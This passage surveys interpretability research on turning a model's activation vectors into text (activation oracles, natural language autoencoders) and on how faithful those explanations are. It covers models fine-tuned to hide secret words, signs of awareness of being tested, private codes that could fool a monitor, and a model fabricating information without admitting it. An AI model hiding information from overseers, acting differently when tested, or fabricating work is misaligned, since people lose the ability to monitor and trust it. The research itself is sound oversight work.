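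The clean neurons are somewhat surprising, because Bricken and colleagues had concluded that limiting activity during training would not produce them. They considered a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it fires on two contexts, the model always has to choose between two tokens:

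one context: loss = ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

two contexts: loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower prediction error even though there is no superposition. But this argument holds only when neurons are scarce. The model in *Sparse Transformer* has a very wide MLP for its size, and children's stories involve relatively few concepts. A larger model trained on more varied text might still have many polysemantic neurons.

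### Mixture-of-experts models and other open questions

The main results of Shabalin and Piotrowski cover models with up to 27 billion parameters and a single MLP in each layer. Mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons per layer. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features has only about two features per neuron, at best enough to match each neuron once per polarity. A transcoder trained on one of these layers matched only 25.6 percent of the neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders of this size for such models.

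Some evidence suggests that neurons are more specific in mixture-of-experts models. In the word-pair test, neurons in the routed experts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B matched the pair 20.1 percent of the time, while neurons in the smaller models without experts almost never did. But each expert may also have polysemantic neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski examined only a few cases.

Researchers also don't yet know how much of a model's behaviour depends on many weak activations acting together. Most of the results in favour of neurons come from keeping only the strongest activations at each token, and the sorting test suggests that neurons become harder to interpret below that range.

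Most of the recent evidence about readability also comes from automated tests. Shabalin and Piotrowski did no systematic human evaluation, and the sorting test requires only that a language model can tell two units apart. A human rating like the one from 2023, with gated neurons split by polarity and passages from the whole activation range, would compare neurons and features more directly.

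## Can a whole activation vector be translated directly into text?

A description of a neuron or learned feature says how one unit behaves across many texts. But someone investigating a particular answer usually wants to know what the model is representing at a specific token in that conversation. The residual vector at that token is the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, so explaining it through its parts could mean reading hundreds of descriptions and guessing how they combine. The logit lens is quicker, but it only gives a list of tokens.

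Since 2024, researchers have also used language models to describe the whole vector in ordinary sentences. These descriptions can express things that no single token or unit represents. But each description applies only to the vector at one point in one text, so researchers can't check it the way they check a description of a neuron, by looking at other texts that activate the same neuron.

### From borrowed prompts to activation oracles

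The first methods needed no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, take a vector from one run of a model and insert it at a placeholder in a second prompt. The model then continues the prompt as if the vector came from an ordinary word there. For example, the second prompt might be "Here is a short explanation of X:", with the vector inserted at X. If the vector came from the end of "The capital of France is", the continuation might mention Paris. jaisood explains in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* that with Patchscopes, the second prompt can also go to a different model.

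Language models don't normally receive a vector from a middle layer in place of a word, so in 2024 Pan and colleagues trained a model to interpret such vectors, a method known as LatentQA. They took vectors from conversations they already knew something about, such as how a system prompt had told the assistant to behave, and trained the model to answer questions about this from the vectors alone. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained a model on about a million examples, which also included yes-or-no questions and predicting the words around a token. They called it an activation oracle.

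Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how an oracle takes in a vector. Its prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question. Early in the oracle's own computation, the residual vector r at each placeholder becomes

r + |r| × h / |h|

Here h is the vector from the model under study, and |h| is its length. If r is (3, 4) and h is (0, 80), then r has length 5, so the oracle rescales h to (0, 5), adds it to r, and continues with (3, 9). Only the direction of h affects the result. When Karvonen and colleagues overwrote r instead of adding to it, the vectors at these positions grew about 100,000-fold during training.

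A common test is a secret-word game. Researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle receives vectors from this model and tries to name the word. Since the word never appears in the text, a correct answer has to come from the vectors. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 20 secret words. The oracles were right between 17 and 65 percent of the time.

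*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses of this approach. Researchers can train an oracle only on facts they already know, and each question gives the oracle a cue. If someone asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without reading the vector.

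### Training on a round trip

Their own method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, needs neither known answers nor questions. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

- The **activation verbalizer** receives a vector h in place of one token in a fixed prompt. It writes an explanation, usually four or five short snippets of text.
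- The **activation reconstructor** reads only this explanation and produces a vector ĥ, its best guess at h. It contains the layers up to the one h came from, plus a trained linear map.

If the reconstructor can recover the vector from the text, the text must contain much of the information in the vector. Training therefore minimises the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

All vectors are first rescaled to length 1, so only their directions count. Researchers usually report the share of variance explained:

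share = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average vector. Suppose the average squared distance is 0.5 between the vectors and h̄, and 0.15 between the vectors and their reconstructions. The share is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average vector would score 0.

Training begins with a warm start, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given a vector from a middle layer. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at random points and summarised what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. Claude never saw the vectors, so its summaries were educated guesses about what they contained. The verbalizer learned to write each summary from the vector at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vector from the summary. After this stage,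 the share of variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same vector, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector. Explanations that produce smaller errors get higher rewards, which makes the verbalizer more likely to write similar ones. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from its errors by ordinary gradient descent. The share of variance explained rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

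The loss doesn't require readable English. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved. The final method therefore also penalises the verbalizer for moving too far from the style it had just after the warm start. To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

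The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each explanation from the Claude versions is about 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation of the vector at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The model then ended the couplet with "rabbit".

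This could have been a lucky guess, since the verbalizer is a language model and can finish a rhyme itself. To test whether the explanation had anything to do with the model's choice, they changed the explanation and used the result to steer the model:

1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned the original and the edited explanation into vectors.
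3. They subtracted the first vector from the second to get a direction, Δ.
4. They added this direction to the model's residual vector at the line break:

new h = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

When α was at least 0.5, so that the added vector was at least half as long as h, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

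The reconstructor can therefore turn a change of wording into a direction that affects the model. This is weaker evidence that the original explanation correctly described a plan, because adding a "mouse" direction might make the word more likely in any context. Replacing the whole vector with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier researchers had located the planning.

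A second experiment avoided the problem of inserting the answer. The system prompt said even numbers would be rewarded, and when the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

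### Invented details and a Russian answer

The explanation of the couplet also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which has nothing to do with the prompt. Explanations often contain such inventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and check each one against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the explanation had the right subject but included a source that the passage didn't mention.

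Claims that appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for themes and repeated claims, and give little weight to details that appear only once. Repeated claims can still be false, because the same verbalizer generates all the explanations and could make the same mistake each time.

Translating activations into text helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the idea that the user's first language was Russian appeared repeatedly in the explanations, long before the model switched languages and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

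The explanations led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Often there is no such independent evidence. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, explanations for 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark suggested that Claude was aware of being tested, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in the model differs between the two settings. But the difference could be a belief about being tested or just a response to how benchmark problems are formatted.

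They argue that reconstruction can't settle such questions, because it tests whether a text identifies a vector, not whether it correctly describes what the vector does. In their example, an explanation contains a list of words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by a claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to identify the vector, in which case replacing the stated purpose with a false one wouldn't necessarily make the reconstruction worse.

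Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, which seems to contradict this. Šekrst and Geld point out that removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated false ones. Reconstruction may therefore depend on how close a claim is to the text's subject, and true claims are on average the closest. That test also covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

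Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee a true description. Let σ be a rule that exchanges words, for example by swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. The verbalizer applies the rule to its finished text, and the reconstructor reverses it before reading:

ĥ = reconstructor(σ⁻¹(σ(explanation))) = reconstructor(explanation)

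The reconstruction is identical, but every explanation of a rabbit now mentions a mouse. The score wouldn't reveal such a swap if training produced one, though the warm start and the style penalty both work against it. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an autoencoder on deliberately implausible explanations. It explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for the standard version, but a judge found only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the standard version.

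In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B relies on individual claims in its explanations to reconstruct activations. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, for example from "1519" to "1619", and measured the drop in a reconstruction score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The unedited explanations scored 0.84, and only 2.1 percent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05.

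This figure is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28 percent of the time. But paraphrasing the explanations barely affected the reconstruction, while hiding their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the explanations' general meaning. Simple classifiers also had trouble finding specific facts in the vectors. The verbalizer may be adding details that the vectors don't contain.

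Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on artificial stories, where the correct description of every vector was known. In all five runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in which false wording helped the reconstructor recover the vector. A separately trained reconstructor given the same explanations depended far less on the false wording but still depended on the true claims.

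Dingeto's proposed repair, RECAP, changes how the model under study is trained. Small linear classifiers learn to read chosen facts from the model's vectors, and training also adjusts the model to reduce their errors, so the facts stay easy to read. With RECAP, the private codes disappeared in the artificial stories. In Pythia-160M, a separate classifier used to check the explanations ranked a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without RECAP. However, new verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time. Developers also have to choose the facts in advance, so the method can't help with a surprise like the Russian answers.

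### Can a reader tell true accounts from false ones?

Denamganaï also tested directly what someone can learn from the explanations. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma 3 12B, a language model wrote short true accounts of the conversation, then up to eight false versions of each that changed one or two claims. Another model, acting as judge, read the explanation and picked the account that the explanation supported.

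False versions can sometimes be spotted from their wording alone. Denamganaï therefore measured a floor by giving the judge evidence from a different conversation, and calculated how much of the remaining gap the right evidence closed:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one. With a floor of 0.56 and a score of 0.615, the gain is 0.055/0.44, or about 12 percent. These were the judge's gains with different kinds of evidence:

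| What the judge read | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |
| Autoencoder explanation, Gemma | about 25% |
| Autoencoder explanation, Qwen | 12% |
| Activation oracle's answer, Gemma | 19% |
| Logit lens tokens | at most 7% |

Identifying which conversation an explanation came from was much easier. On this task, methods that used the explanation or the vector had gains of 58 to 74 percent for Qwen. This is Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying and describing. The comparison may be unfair to the oracle, which received only the request "Describe this text." and vectors from a layer it hadn't been trained on.

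The more important test was whether the explanations showed if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which readers can't tell from the conversation alone. Denamganaï determined whether it had by running the model again without the hint. A linear classifier could detect the hint's effect in the vectors of both models, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges could infer little about its effect from them.

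### Does the text come from the vector or from the context?

A verbalizer might work out roughly what the model's input text was and then make its own inferences from it. Its description could then be accurate without revealing anything about how the model processed the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some commonly used tasks, descriptions of activations seem to add nothing to what the verbalizer could learn from the input text.

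*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports tests of a released oracle that support the same conclusion. The oracle was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B, scoring 0.55 where guessing gives 0.5. It was better at recovering nearby text. When predicting the previous token in a model's written reasoning, it had an F1 score of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for a language model that saw the same tokens as text. For the next token, the scores were 0.38 and 0.30.

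However, the context doesn't fully account for the explanations. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) played the secret-word game with four models, each in three versions that hid "moon", "ship" or "snow". They gave all three versions of a model the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and used the original model's autoencoder to explain the vectors. At positions where the text was identical, the explanations named the version's own secret word 12 to 25 percent of the time, and another version's word at most 2.8 percent of the time. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the vectors.

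Arithmetic with vectors provides further evidence. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, calculated combinations such as

king − man + woman

and had the verbalizer describe the result. If the directions carry meaning, the explanation should mention "queen". When they took the vectors at the words themselves, between 80 and 87 percent of explanations named the expected word, while the subtracted word almost never appeared. In cases where the last word's vector alone never led to the expected word, the combination still did so 77 to 82 percent of the time. No text had produced these combined vectors, so the verbalizer couldn't have recovered the answer from a context. But the test covers only simple associations between words, not claims about what a model is planning.

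*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a different fix that uses two models. The first turns the vector into text without seeing the question, so the question cannot influence how it reads the vector. The second answers the question using only this text. It can still draw wrong conclusions, but a person can check its answer against the text.

### Oracles that learn not to answer

An oracle can also fail to report something that is clearly present. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expected an oracle to get better at finding a model's secret word after training on that model's activations. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on different versions. For models that gave hints willingly and had been trained only on the game, the results were the opposite of what they expected:

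| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The difference was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, which were harder for every oracle. Linear classifiers could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but left it out of its answer. A plausible reason is that the word's trace was present in every training example, so it never helped the oracle choose between answers. Training may have led the oracle to ignore it.

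An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help in judging whether its answer is right. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles, and none gave useful confidence numbers. One, for Qwen3.6-27B, gave 100 percent confidence to both a right and a wrong answer, and its stated confidence was higher on average when it was wrong.

Repeating the question worked better. The researchers asked each oracle 20 times, with some randomness, and took the share of identical answers as its confidence. In the same example, this gave 75 percent for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one. If the possible answers are known in advance, calculating the probability the oracle assigns to each works better still. Choosing the most probable of the 20 secret words raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for one. But an investigator who doesn't know a model's secret usually has no such list.

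### The November 2026 evaluation

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) builds tests that resemble an investigator's work and applies them to Qwen3-8B.

The first test looked for knowledge that Qwen3-8B has but can't report. The model had to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. It received either the text itself or explanations of its own vectors at four to eight places in the text. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the explanations revealed information that Qwen3-8B couldn't report but that a stronger model could infer from the text.

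The second test was whether the explanations could reveal why the model had made a mistake. Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. If it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, the hint had misled it. A judge had to distinguish these cases from ordinary mistakes using the explanation of the activation vector at the last square. Neither training beyond the early stage nor any of the changes to the method improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the vectors may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have answered. Denamganaï's classifier found such information, though in other models and with a different kind of hint.

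For the third test, they gave the model office tasks that were missing information it needed, and kept the cases in which it made up the information without admitting it. Explanations of the made-up passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1 percent of honest transcripts set off a false alarm. But the results varied too much between training runs to show which version of the method was best.

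Bazzani and Mossing then gave the verbalizer vectors from 28 layers instead of one, because some secret words were easier to read in earlier layers. They also gave it a weighted mixture of the vectors from earlier tokens. Finally, they added a short last stage in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared the explanations with the text and rewarded accurate claims. Together, these changes improved most of the test results and made the claims about the text considerably more accurate.

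Rewarding accuracy throughout training reduced the verbalizer's false claims, but mainly by making its claims vaguer. For example, one passage described a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard verbalizer wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy from the start mentioned only a "likely university setting". Bazzani and Mossing therefore limited this reward to the last 50 of 550 training steps.

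To reduce the work of reading long transcripts, they also tried averaging the vectors of neighbouring tokens and explaining the average. Averaging made fabrications easier to detect as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the fabricated passage. It also made secret words harder to find, because their traces were concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn.

They also checked how high a verbalizer could score on reconstruction just by quoting the text. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the original text explained 0.64 of the variance. A verbalizer given the vectors of 12 neighbouring tokens reached about 0.8, but its explanations copied an average of 11 tokens in a row from the text, compared with about three for the standard version.

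Longer training gave the clearest evidence against relying on reconstruction. Every test result improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the verbalizers kept getting better at revealing secret words, but got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the method the model had used to solve a maths problem. Reconstruction improved throughout.
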